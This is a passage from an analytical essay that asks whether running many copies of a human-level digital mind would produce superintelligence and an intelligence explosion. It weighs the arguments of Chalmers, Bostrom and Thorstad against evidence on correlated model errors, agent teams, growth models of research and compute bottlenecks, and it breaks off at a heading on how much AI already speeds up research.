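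To choose correctly, people would have to know which changes in the two brains stored the same lesson. This difficulty underlies the conditions that Moravec and Bostrom placed on pooling memories. Copies of a trained network partly avoid the problem because they all calculate their changes from a shared measure of error. Nobody knows whether a brain's learning rules produce changes that can be averaged in the same way.

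Frequent averaging would also be strange for the emulated people. If one copy were in a meeting while another was asleep, synchronising could leave both in a blurred mixture of the two states.

Nobody has tested any of this, because no emulation yet learns as the original animal does. Once one does, researchers could extend the smell test for emulated flies. They could teach two copies to avoid different smells, combine the resulting changes in one emulated fly, and check whether it avoids both smells and can still do everything else.

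In *Coalescing Minds* (2012), Kaj Sotala and Harri Valpola proposed connecting minds instead of averaging them. Surgeons sometimes treat severe epilepsy by cutting the bundle of roughly 200 million fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and the halves then behave in some ways like separate minds. Sotala and Valpola imagined doing the reverse by connecting two brains artificially, which could achieve anything from better communication to a complete merger. An artificial extension of the brain, which they called an exocortex, might provide the link. They also suggested that people could share memories without merging permanently.

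This proposal relies on the brain's ability to learn to use new connections, so it might not require people to understand exactly how memories are stored. But it would join two minds into one larger mind that still needs the hardware of both. It wouldn't give every copy the knowledge of all the others. Directly connecting every pair among a million brains would take about 500 billion links.

Copying could still spread one mind's knowledge without any merging, since every copy of an emulated surgeon would start with the surgeon's full training. But copying alone would not produce a surgeon who also knows what an emulated engineer has learned. To combine their knowledge, one would have to study the other's subject, perhaps at several times human speed, or the two would have to work as a team.

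## Judging whether many equal minds amount to a superintelligence

Suppose steps 1 to 4 succeed and someone is running a million copies of a digital mind as capable as a good engineer. The group can do far more engineering work than any person, but to satisfy step 5 it must also greatly outperform the best humans in nearly every cognitive domain, which includes solving problems that the best engineers can't.

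### What the word means

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci complained that claims like this one have no clear meaning. After hearing Chalmers lecture, he wrote for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies that Chalmers had refused to define human-level AI or either of the two levels above it. Pigliucci added that intelligence is hard to analyse and even harder to measure, and that without a way to measure it, nobody could tell the levels apart.

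Chalmers's published paper defines "AI+" as AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", his term for superintelligence, as AI at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. Nobody can yet measure that gap, because no existing scale runs from mice to people and then the same distance again. Chalmers concedes that the choice of scale matters. For example, a score of 1,000 is ten times a score of 100, but on a logarithmic scale the same two scores are 3 and 2.

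Chalmers proposed dropping the word "intelligence" and comparing specific capacities instead, such as programming or some kind of reasoning. The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected that human concerns will distort any measure people devise. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something people care about.

This works well enough for step 5. We can list domains, such as proving theorems, designing chips, diagnosing patients and negotiating treaties, and ask whether the group beats the best humans in each. "Greatly" and "nearly every" are vague, but no vaguer than many words we use successfully. The drawback for defenders of the argument is that they can no longer treat success in one domain as evidence about another. People who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, but Chalmers considers it an open question how far this holds for artificial systems.

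### Speed, numbers and quality

The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises the three forms of superintelligence that Bostrom describes in his book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It is best at work that divides into parts, and people can improve it by adding members or organising them better. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice, much as humans can do things that other animals can't, such as long division, which no number of dogs could work out however long they had.

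Copying directly supplies only the collective form of superintelligence. Speed depends mainly on the hardware. By the estimates for step 3, concentrating today's chips on fewer copies would make an emulation at most about five times faster than a person. Copying doesn't improve quality, because each copy starts with the same abilities as the original.

Bostrom thought that any of the three forms could eventually produce the others. For example, a large enough team of human-level engineers might design a mind of higher quality. That may be true, but the superintelligence would then come from the team's research, which belongs to step 6, so this reply doesn't support step 5.

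### Why a better emulation is not a cleverer mind

Chalmers's argument for getting beyond human level has three premises:

- (i) If people create human-level AI, they will do so by an extendible method.
- (ii) If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
- (iii) Extending it will produce an AI more intelligent than any human.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems, so the last two premises are true by definition and the argument depends on the first. Emulation is a problem for that premise because even a perfect emulation has only the abilities of the person who was scanned. If that person could never follow a proof in advanced geometry, a million perfect emulations of them couldn't either.

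Chalmers replies that a weaker form of premise (i) is still defensible, one that only requires emulation to lead people soon to some other method that is extendible. He expects emulations to help with this, which they could do if people ran them fast or in large clusters, modified them, or studied how they think.

Modification seems the most promising of these. An experimenter could change one copy, test it against an unmodified copy and restore the original if the change did damage, which nobody can do with a living brain. The emulated person might object to being modified, however. The suggestion about clusters is a weaker defence of step 5 because it assumes that a large group of copies would be much better at research than people are, which is part of what step 5 has to show.

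An opponent could also say that human brains are at a peak, so that every small change makes them worse. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had reached a limit so soon after producing human intelligence.

The objection is much weaker against the trained-network version, because developers can often make a network more capable by improving its learning algorithm or training it for longer. But that improvement comes from training, not from copying, which only adds more instances of the same network.

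### Whether speed could be enough

Chalmers stipulates that running a mind faster does not make it more intelligent. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter questioned how clear this distinction between speed and intelligence is. Hanson reports in *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter wasn't sure anything could be much more intelligent than a human, as opposed to thinking faster, but was sure there was plenty of room for improvement overall.

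Chalmers agreed that the boundary is hard to draw. He imagined a being that could do in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project did in five years. He thought this being would be at least as far above us as we are above dogs, even if each mind inside it were no cleverer than a human genius. Many fast minds could therefore come very close to superintelligence without any better way of thinking than ours.

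In Chalmers's example, geniuses complete the five-year Manhattan Project in one second. Five years is about 158 million seconds, so each of them would have to think about 158 million times faster than a person. At the fivefold speed estimated for emulations on current chips, the project would take a year. It would probably take longer, because much of the work consisted of building reactors and factories, which nobody can do in a second however fast they think. Bostrom noted that electronic components can work ten million times faster than neurons, but an emulation needs many component operations to reproduce what one neuron does. So the example shows that enough speed would amount to superintelligence, but it doesn't show that the copies would think that fast.

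### Whether human societies already show it

Foresight Institute's *More Thoughts on the Singularity Summit* argues that human societies are already proof that a collection of ordinary minds can be superintelligent. The article proposes putting a thousand emulated brains in a box, giving them ways to communicate, and running them as fast as possible. Their owners could try different ways of organising them and keep whichever worked best. The article cites the scientific community of the past 500 years as evidence that organisation can produce rapid growth in ability.

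Organisations can do things that no individual can, such as designing and building an airliner. But if societies count as superintelligent, then superintelligence already exists, and a group of copied minds is remarkable only if it outperforms existing societies. A thousand emulated scientists running at human speed would be a medium-sized research institute. Any advantage over such an institute would have to come from running faster, having the same goals, or using a better form of organisation that someone still has to discover.

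Hanson similarly argued against Chalmers that culture and rising IQ scores are already making people more intelligent, and that these trends would eventually lead to superintelligence even without AI. Chalmers replied that the pace matters. IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, which would add 90 points in 300 years, a large gain but far smaller than the difference between a mouse and a human.

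Societies also provide some evidence about the effect of adding more minds. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number of advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The commenter blamed organisation, since scientists can't read or even notice most of what other scientists produce. Another commenter, who does experiments on graphene, replied that the easy discoveries had already been made. Their own first graphene experiment was simple, and each one since had been much harder.

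I wouldn't rely on the exact figures, because a list of great advances has limited space, so advances per scientist will appear to fall as the number of scientists grows, even if science is speeding up. But both explanations would apply to copies, since a million new researchers would face the same hard problems and have a million researchers' worth of papers to read.

### When someone can check the answers

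The case for copying is strongest when a right answer is hard to find but easy to recognise. If each try has a chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 independent tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. A million copies making one try each would have the same chance of solving a problem where each try had a three-in-a-million chance of success. One copy trying that problem once a day would need about 900 years on average. From the outside, the group would look like a mind of higher quality, since it would regularly solve problems that none of its members could expect to solve alone.

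The formula should use the chance of success on the particular problem, because an average over many problems makes the result too optimistic. Suppose a model has a 2% chance on half the problems and none on the rest, so its average chance is 1%. With 300 tries per problem, it will solve almost all of the first half and none of the others, or about 50% overall, while the formula applied to the average gives 95%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that any such variation in difficulty lowers the success rate below what the formula gives for the average.

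They also show that when difficulty varies in one common way, the failure rate falls as a power of the number of tries. If each tenfold increase in tries halved the number of unsolved problems, for instance, a million tries would leave 1/64 as many unsolved as a single try. This fits experiments by Brown and colleagues in 2024, which *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) summarises. In mathematics, programming and formal proofs, the share of problems with at least one correct answer grew roughly as a power law in the number of tries.

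The check also has to be very reliable. If each of the million copies has a three-in-a-million chance of finding the right answer, and the checker accepts one in every thousand wrong answers, it will accept about three right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. Proof-checking software makes too few mistakes for this to matter much, but a short set of software tests or a trained network that scores answers could easily accept one wrong answer in a thousand.

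### When nobody can check

Without a checker, the group usually chooses among its answers by voting or averaging. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) measured how much accuracy this loses. A language model tried each of 441 hard geometry problems 16 times, and 24% of the tries were correct. The 16 tries often included a correct answer that a majority vote missed. A better way of choosing closed only 12.5% of the gap between majority voting and picking a correct answer whenever there was one.

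Averaging can't remove a mistake that all the copies share. Suppose many copies estimate the cost of a bridge, and the correlation between any two copies' errors is 0.3. This is equivalent to each error having a shared part, with 30% of the variance, and a private part with 70%. Averaging more copies shrinks the private part towards zero but leaves the shared part as it was. In general, if the correlation is ρ, then n copies are worth this many independent judges:

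n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, which is about 3.3 when ρ is 0.3.

| Copies | Independent judges they are worth | Typical error, compared with one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 61% |
| 100 | 3.26 | 55% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.33 | 55% |

Statisticians have long used this formula for surveys, because ten people from one household tell a pollster less than ten strangers do. Bay and Yearick apply it to repeated answers from one language model. They stress that the formula gives a limit on the accuracy of an average, and that voting has a separate limit.

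A vote among many copies of a model settles on the answer the model gives most often. Suppose a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and its most common wrong answer 30% of the time. A vote among a thousand copies will almost always be right. If the percentages are reversed, the vote will almost always be wrong, whereas a single copy would be right 30% of the time. Adding copies therefore makes the group more consistent, but it improves accuracy only on questions where the model's most common answer is right. According to Bay and Yearick, a few dozen tries are usually enough to settle the vote.

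### How alike the errors are

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic, even for models from different companies. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 questions about language and everyday reasoning. In one set, the models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

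On that set, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to only 2.2 independent judges. Adding more models of the same kind could not raise this above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model and roughly 94% for a simulated panel whose errors were independent. On the other two sets, the majority vote did worse than the best single model.

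The comparison with the best model in the panel is a little harsh, because nobody knows which model is best until they have the answers. The average model was right about 67.5% of the time, so voting did help someone who would otherwise have had to pick a model at random. Some of the shared errors may also come from reading a question in a reasonable way that most people didn't.

A much larger study, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), found the same pattern. It measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both got a multiple-choice question wrong. On one set of 14,042 questions answered by 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices among the wrong answers. On another set, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they matched 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random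 choices.

Random choice is a weak baseline, since some wrong answers tempt people too. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when different companies had built them on different designs, which is more worrying for step 5. If this trend continues, better models will gain less from voting with one another.

Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to stop models from making the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

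Copies of one mind should be more alike than any of these models. If a network's answers have no random variation, its copies will all make the same mistakes, so a million of them will judge no better than one. Having copies check one another has the same weakness. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that a model used to mark other models' answers overrates weaker models, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given itself.

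The copies' errors could be more independent if they had studied different evidence or trained for different jobs. But this conflicts with step 4, because pooling knowledge through weights makes the copies alike. The more completely they combine what they have learned, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. An owner would have to choose between giving every copy the latest lesson and keeping the copies different enough that some might notice when it is wrong.

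### When one step has to wait for another

Some work can't go faster with more workers because each step needs the result of the one before. The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this point about parallel computers in 1967. If a fraction s of a task must happen in sequence and N workers share the rest perfectly, the speedup is:

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a tenth of a task can't be divided among copies (s = 0.1), ten copies finish it 5.3 times as fast as one, 100 copies finish it 9.2 times as fast, and a million copies finish it just under ten times as fast. So if a project would take one person ten years, and one year of that work can't be divided, it will take at least a year however many copies join.

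Running each copy faster would help with the sequential part too. At five times human speed, the limit rises from 10 to 50 if the sequential part is all thinking, but stays closer to 10 if it is mostly waiting for cells to grow or for a factory to finish a chip.

Amdahl's formula also leaves out the time workers spend keeping one another informed. Suppose each worker on the ten-year project adds meetings and messages that delay everyone by 0.1% of the original ten years. The project would then finish fastest with thirty workers, in 1.6 years. With 900, it would take ten years again.

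These limits apply to finishing one task quickly. A million copies could still work on a million unrelated tasks at once without waiting for each other. That would be very valuable, but step 5 is supposed to go beyond this "mountain of ordinary work."

### Experiments with teams of agents

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) ran the most thorough test so far of whether teams of AI agents outperform single agents. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In one kind of team, the agents worked separately and their outputs were simply joined together. In the others, the agents reported to a coordinator, debated with one another, or did both. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent.

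The table gives the average percentage of tasks completed.

| Kind of task | One agent | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35 | 63 | 55 |
| Finding information on the web | 32 | 35 | 21 |
| Routine office work | 63 | 66 | 56 |
| Using a computer's command line | 34 | 35 | 28 |
| Fixing faults in software | 52 | 51 | 44 |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57 | 35 | 17 |

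Teams helped a great deal with financial analysis, where one agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at the effects on operations. But they did worse than a single agent at planning in Minecraft. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and built it. A team had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory, although any agent could have seen both immediately, and then used up its budget discussing the results.

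On the other four kinds of task, the best team did about as well as a single agent. The software and command-line results come from only 20 tasks each, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the small differences there can't be distinguished from chance. Across all the benchmarks and kinds of team, using a team lowered performance by 0.3% on average.

The researchers also found that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. Office work is a partial exception, since debating teams did slightly better than a single agent there even though the single agent already did well. If the pattern holds for newer models, which are much more capable than those in the experiment, teams would add less as each member improved.

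But these results are a poor guide to step 5, because the experiment divided a fixed budget among the agents. Four agents sharing one agent's budget can each do only a quarter as much thinking, whereas step 3 gives every copy its own computing. With separate budgets, a sensibly organised team need never do much worse than one agent, because it can let one member do the work and ignore the others. The harm in Minecraft came from bad organisation, so such a team could avoid it, but nothing in the results suggests that extra copies would have helped there.

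Checking consistently reduced factual errors. Teams whose members or coordinator examined one another's work made 23% fewer than a single agent, while teams that only combined their outputs made about 5% more. Among 13 teams that mixed different models, those with a coordinator did worse than teams made up only of the stronger model, but those that debated did slightly better.

The largest teams in the study had nine agents. One of Google's weaker models did best in teams of seven and got worse in larger ones. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar number for token use. When agents built web applications together, each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight and more in larger teams. But a larger team might still have built a better application or finished sooner.

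Nobody can predict from teams of nine how a million copies would perform. A million people who all had to consult one another would get nothing done either, so people organize themselves through departments, managers and markets. Copies might find arrangements that suit them better. However, agents gained most on tasks that people could already divide among themselves, and no experiment has shown a team of equal agents becoming superhuman at work that can't be divided or reliably checked.

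Copying alone therefore isn't enough to make a human-level mind superintelligent in nearly every domain. It could be enough in domains where answers are easy to check and many attempts can run at once, such as proving theorems and some kinds of programming. In the trained-network version, a network that completes step 2 will probably already be far above human level at many tasks, and better training could raise its weaker abilities. That would satisfy step 5, but the million copies would have contributed very little.

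## Judging whether the gains would become an intelligence explosion

A group of copies that falls short of superintelligence could still do AI research, which might produce the better minds that copying alone did not. Step 6 is the claim that this research would set off an intelligence explosion. People have used computers to design better computers for decades without causing one, so showing that AI helps improve AI isn't enough to establish Step 6.

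### Good's loop

Good argued that a machine better than every human at designing machines could design a better one than any human could. Since humans designed the first machine, it could design one better than itself, and so on. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. But his argument shows only that each machine could be better than the last. The second might be 1% better than the first and take twenty years to build. Good's argument also leaves out that AI is built by thousands of people working together with enormous computers. A machine could be smarter than each of them and still be worse at building AI than their company. A million copies would have a better chance of outdoing the company, so this is one place where step 3 supports step 6.

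Chalmers sets the size of each step with a "proportionality thesis", under which an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and so on, then intelligence grows more than a hundredfold in 49 generations.

Chalmers considers this the most crucial assumption in his argument and describes how it might fail. Suppose a 10% gain leads to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … approaches about 1.21, so the machines keep improving but never get more than about 21% beyond the starting point.

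McDermott objected that a series of shrinking gains like this one reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument stipulates a minimum gain for every generation, which rules out such a series. This answers the logical objection, but the argument still needs evidence that real machines would keep achieving the minimum. Chalmers expects more intelligent systems to leap to new methods instead of refining old ones, but admits that he has no conclusive argument for this.

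Shrinking gains don't always reach a limit either. If each generation's gain were 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would eventually pass any level, but it would take about 620 generations to double. "Diminishing returns" can therefore mean that intelligence levels off, that it keeps growing very slowly or, under some conditions, even that its growth accelerates.

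### Research that speeds itself up

To find those conditions, economists use a model of how research builds on earlier research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. In its simplest form:

dA/dt = A^φ × L^λ

A is the level of software, measured by how little computing it takes to reach a given ability, and L is the amount of research labour. If φ is below 1, the same number of researchers produces smaller percentage gains as A rises, because the easier ideas have already been found. If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress, because some of them duplicate one another's work.

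With human researchers, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. AI researchers change this. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run roughly twice as many of them, so L rises in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(φ + λ − 1), which increases over time if φ + λ is more than 1. This is the same as saying that

r = λ/(1 − φ)

is more than 1. In words, r is how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If doubling the effort more than doubles the software, the improved software supplies more than enough new researchers to keep up the pace.

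The table shows what happens when 1 − φ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| λ | r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | about 7% slower | 13.9 years |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | the same | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | about 7% quicker | 7.5 years |
| 1.0 | 2.0 | about 29% quicker | 3.3 years |

When r is 1.2, the equation gives infinite software efficiency after about 15 years. Physical limits would prevent this, but ten doublings are enough for a thousandfold improvement.

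Growth changes only gradually as r passes 1. The first three doublings take 3.2 years when r is 0.8 and 2.8 years when it is 1.2, so it would be hard to tell from early progress whether r was above or below 1. The starting speed matters at least as much as r. If the first doubling took a month, software would improve a thousandfold in 14 months even with r at 0.8. Most people would call that an explosion, even though each doubling would take longer than the last.

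### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad gives five reasons to doubt that growth like this would last, starting with the burden of proof. He argues that the claim that growth would keep accelerating until machines are as far beyond us as we are beyond mice is extraordinary, so it needs extraordinary evidence. Rapid growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a 1960 model extended the acceleration to an infinite population by 2026, but the actual figure is a little over 8 billion.

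Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas become harder to find, because researchers find the easy ones first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States, and by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. His most relevant example comes from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who studied Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept up the pace only by spending far more on research.

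AI researchers would face the same problem, because new ideas get harder to find no matter who is looking. But growth can still accelerate, as the third row of the table shows. In that row, research productivity falls by about 30% with every doubling, or 32-fold over ten doublings, yet progress speeds up because the number of researchers grows faster than the difficulty.

Bloom's own figures support the same point. Moore's law implies about 21 doublings of transistor counts in those 43 years, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or a little over four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore came with about five doublings of transistors, so r was about 5. Progress would have accelerated sharply if better chips had produced proportionally more chip researchers, but they didn't, because the researchers were people. Thorstad's best example of diminishing returns is therefore compatible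 with an explosion, though this doesn't show that r is 5 for AI software.

Bottlenecks are a better reason for doubt. Thorstad argues, as in Amdahl's law, that the parts of a process that can't speed up limit the whole. Improving hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and any of these could hold up the rest. He adds that growth runs into physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chips overheat if they use too much power. Neither limit prevents improvements to software that runs on existing chips. Thorstad suggests that algorithms may also be close to the best possible, but they can't have been very close in 2019, because the computing needed to match GPT-2, a language model from that year, has since fallen about 700-fold, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

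Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the things that produce it. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

Some of this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, and a player's odds of beating a fixed opponent rise tenfold with every 400 points, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. But defenders can't choose whichever scale suits them either. Their case is stronger if they count researchers instead of measuring intelligence. A thousand times as much computing can run a thousand times as many copies, even if it doesn't make a mind a thousand times cleverer. Copying therefore gives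 step 6 support that Good's single machine lacked, provided that more copies produce more research.

### The evidence from Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad also finds that Chalmers and Bostrom give very little evidence for their growth assumptions. Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing. Turing was only somewhat more able than an average person, on this account, but the difference in what they designed was large, since Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important.

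This is one example from the very beginning of computing, when easy improvements were plentiful, so it can't show that gains would stay proportionate through dozens of generations. Thorstad also points out that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers, so the example could equally show that intelligence and design ability don't always go together.

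Chalmers's proposal to compare specific abilities instead of intelligence partly answers this. If systems that are better at programming can create systems that are better still, programming ability will explode, and the abilities that depend on it will improve too. But this conclusion is narrower, because programming ability might explode without much improvement in negotiating treaties, and superintelligence requires both.

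Bostrom wrote that a system's rate of improvement equals the design effort applied to it divided by its "recalcitrance", or how hard it is to improve. If effort rises in proportion to intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, growth is only exponential. To get an explosion, he supposed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises. With his figures, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

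Bostrom supported this by claiming that computing capacity had been doubling every 18 months with roughly constant effort. But Bloom's figures show that the effort rose enormously, and computing capacity isn't the same as intelligence. Thorstad is right here. Bostrom also suggests tidying up the first emulation, giving an AI more to read and buying more hardware. These would all help for a while, but he gives no reason to expect the gains to last. His suggestion that one clever software idea might be enough is possible but unsupported by evidence.

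But Bostrom assumed more than he needed. In the growth model, his assumption corresponds to φ = 1, which means that doubling the software never gets harder. Acceleration requires only that r be above 1, which is possible even if ideas become a good deal harder to find. Thorstad shows only that Chalmers and Bostrom didn't establish their growth rates, and he leaves the value of r open.

### Arguments that might prove too much

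After one of Chalmers's talks, a teacher in the audience offered a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher who is better than any existing teacher at all kinds of teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would be a teaching explosion. Nobody believes this conclusion, but the argument for it has the same form as Good's.

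Chalmers answers that we may have no way to train a superteacher, that being 10% better at teaching need not make one's pupils 10% better at it, and that pupils' brains limit what they can learn. The last point doesn't apply to AI, because its designers can change the "brain" as well as the lessons. But the parody shows that Good's argument isn't enough by itself, because its conclusion depends on whether the gains are proportionate.

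The philosopher Jesse Prinz argued that if intelligence explosions are likely, one has probably happened already, and the resulting superintelligence could run vast numbers of simulated worlds. Most minds like ours would then be simulated, so we probably are too. Our creators would have reason to destroy us before we built something that threatened them. So if explosions are likely in general, it seems we won't have one ourselves.

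Chalmers replies that a superintelligence would probably run millions of simulations at once without watching them, much as scientists leave programs running overnight, and could design them so that nothing inside was dangerous. He also counts being destroyed as a defeater, and his conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters. Prinz's objection depends on somebody else's explosion having succeeded, so it can't show that step 6 is impossible.

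François Chollet, an AI researcher, argued in 2017 that we can already observe self-improving systems. Science improves the tools that scientists use, and civilisation as a whole improves itself, but he said progress has been roughly steady because each advance is harder than the last. He also argued that civilisation, rather than any individual mind, designs AI, so making one mind cleverer might change little.

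Chollet is right about individual minds, but a million copies aren't an individual. Science also lacks the most important link in the growth model, in which discoveries lead directly to more researchers. A discovery in physics doesn't create new physicists, who take more than twenty years to raise and educate. If a discovery in AI immediately doubled the number of AI researchers, the history of science would be a poor guide to what followed.

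### Estimating the returns to research

So the argument depends on the value of r, and nobody has measured it well. Cunningham and colleagues cite two studies of past software progress, one from Epoch AI and one from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Both suggest that φ is below 1, so software wouldn't accelerate with a constant number of researchers. These estimates don't settle whether r is above 1, because r also depends on λ and on AI supplying the extra researchers.

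A rough calculation shows why r is hard to estimate. The computing needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in about seven years, which is roughly 9.5 doublings of efficiency. If research effort grew less than 700-fold over the same period, r was above 1. The number of researchers surely grew by less than that, but the computing they used for experiments may have grown by more, so whether r was above 1 depends on whether that computing counts as research effort.

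The figure of 9.5 doublings is also uncertain. It comes from a 700-fold gain in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year, but Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that most evidence points to a gain of several times a year, and perhaps ten times or more. At tenfold a year, software would have doubled 23 times in those seven years, and the estimate of r would be about two and a half times as high.

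Some of the gains may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models using each year's published methods and each year's public text collections, from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better models and training methods made it 3.7 times more efficient, though the experiments were tiny by current standards. AI researchers can filter and write training data, so this doesn't rule out a feedback loop. But adding researchers wouldn't reproduce any gains that came from collecting more human text.

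Cunningham and colleagues avoid some of these problems by estimating the strength of the loop directly. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that AI progress would accelerate without any extra people or computing if each additional point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents arrived. Over ten points, gains of 9% compound to a 2.4-fold increase in productivity, and gains of 15% to a fourfold increase.

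By this estimate, the loop exists but wasn't strong enough in September 2026 to sustain an acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and say that the 9% has been rising, so the loop could soon pass the threshold. It could also weaken again. They describe possible growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until people, data or computing run short. They also say that full automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee an explosion, contrary to what Good thought.

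### Whether experiments would run short of computing

AI researchers test their ideas by training models, which takes chips. If step 6 relies on software alone, the number of chips stays fixed while the number of artificial researchers grows rapidly, and they might end up waiting for the same machines.

Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. Plenty of labour can make up for a lack of computing if the elasticity is above 1, but not if it is below 1. In the table's invented example, labour and computing start out equally important, and labour grows while computing stays fixed.

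| Research labour | Research output, elasticity 0.5 | Research output, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as much | 1.8 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times as much | 2.0 times | 250,000 times |

In the middle column, having a million times as many researchers only doubles the output, so a single number determines whether copying leads to an explosion or to almost nothing.

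Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic model gave an elasticity above 1. The estimate fell below 1 in a second version, which accounted for full-sized experiments needing more compute each year as the best models grow. The same data can therefore support either side, depending on whether a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the best models.

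Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives some evidence that the gain from a better algorithm can depend on the size of the training run. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. It was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of about 10^15 operations, 28 times at 10^17, and an estimated 91 times at the size researchers used when they introduced it in 2017. Artificial researchers confined to small experiments might therefore have underestimated one of the most important ideas in the field. With a fixed amount of computing power, they also couldn't have obtained the larger gains from bigger training runs.

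Defenders can reply that if computing stays fixed, the best models would stop growing too, so full-sized experiments would stop needing more computing. Better software would reduce the amount each one needs. A million careful researchers might also choose their experiments better and learn more from each. These replies are reasonable, but they need evidence from a period in which computing didn't grow, and there hasn't been one since deep learning took off.

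According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), new security rules in August cut the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its Astra models by 59% in a week. Researchers moved other experiments onto the freed chips so quickly that this made up for about 85% of the drop, so they evidently had a backlog of experiments waiting for computing power. This shows that chips are scarce, but not that more labour would be useless without more chips.

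Human researchers could be the bottleneck instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) examines when AI can replace them, leaving aside the shortage of computing for experiments. It distinguishes more efficient AI, which does more research on the same chips, from more capable AI, which can do tasks that previously only humans could do. Research requires all its tasks to be done, so more efficient copies help less and less while some tasks still require a person. For example, if the copies lack judgement about which ideas to pursue, running more of them won't provide it.

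### How much AI already speeds up research

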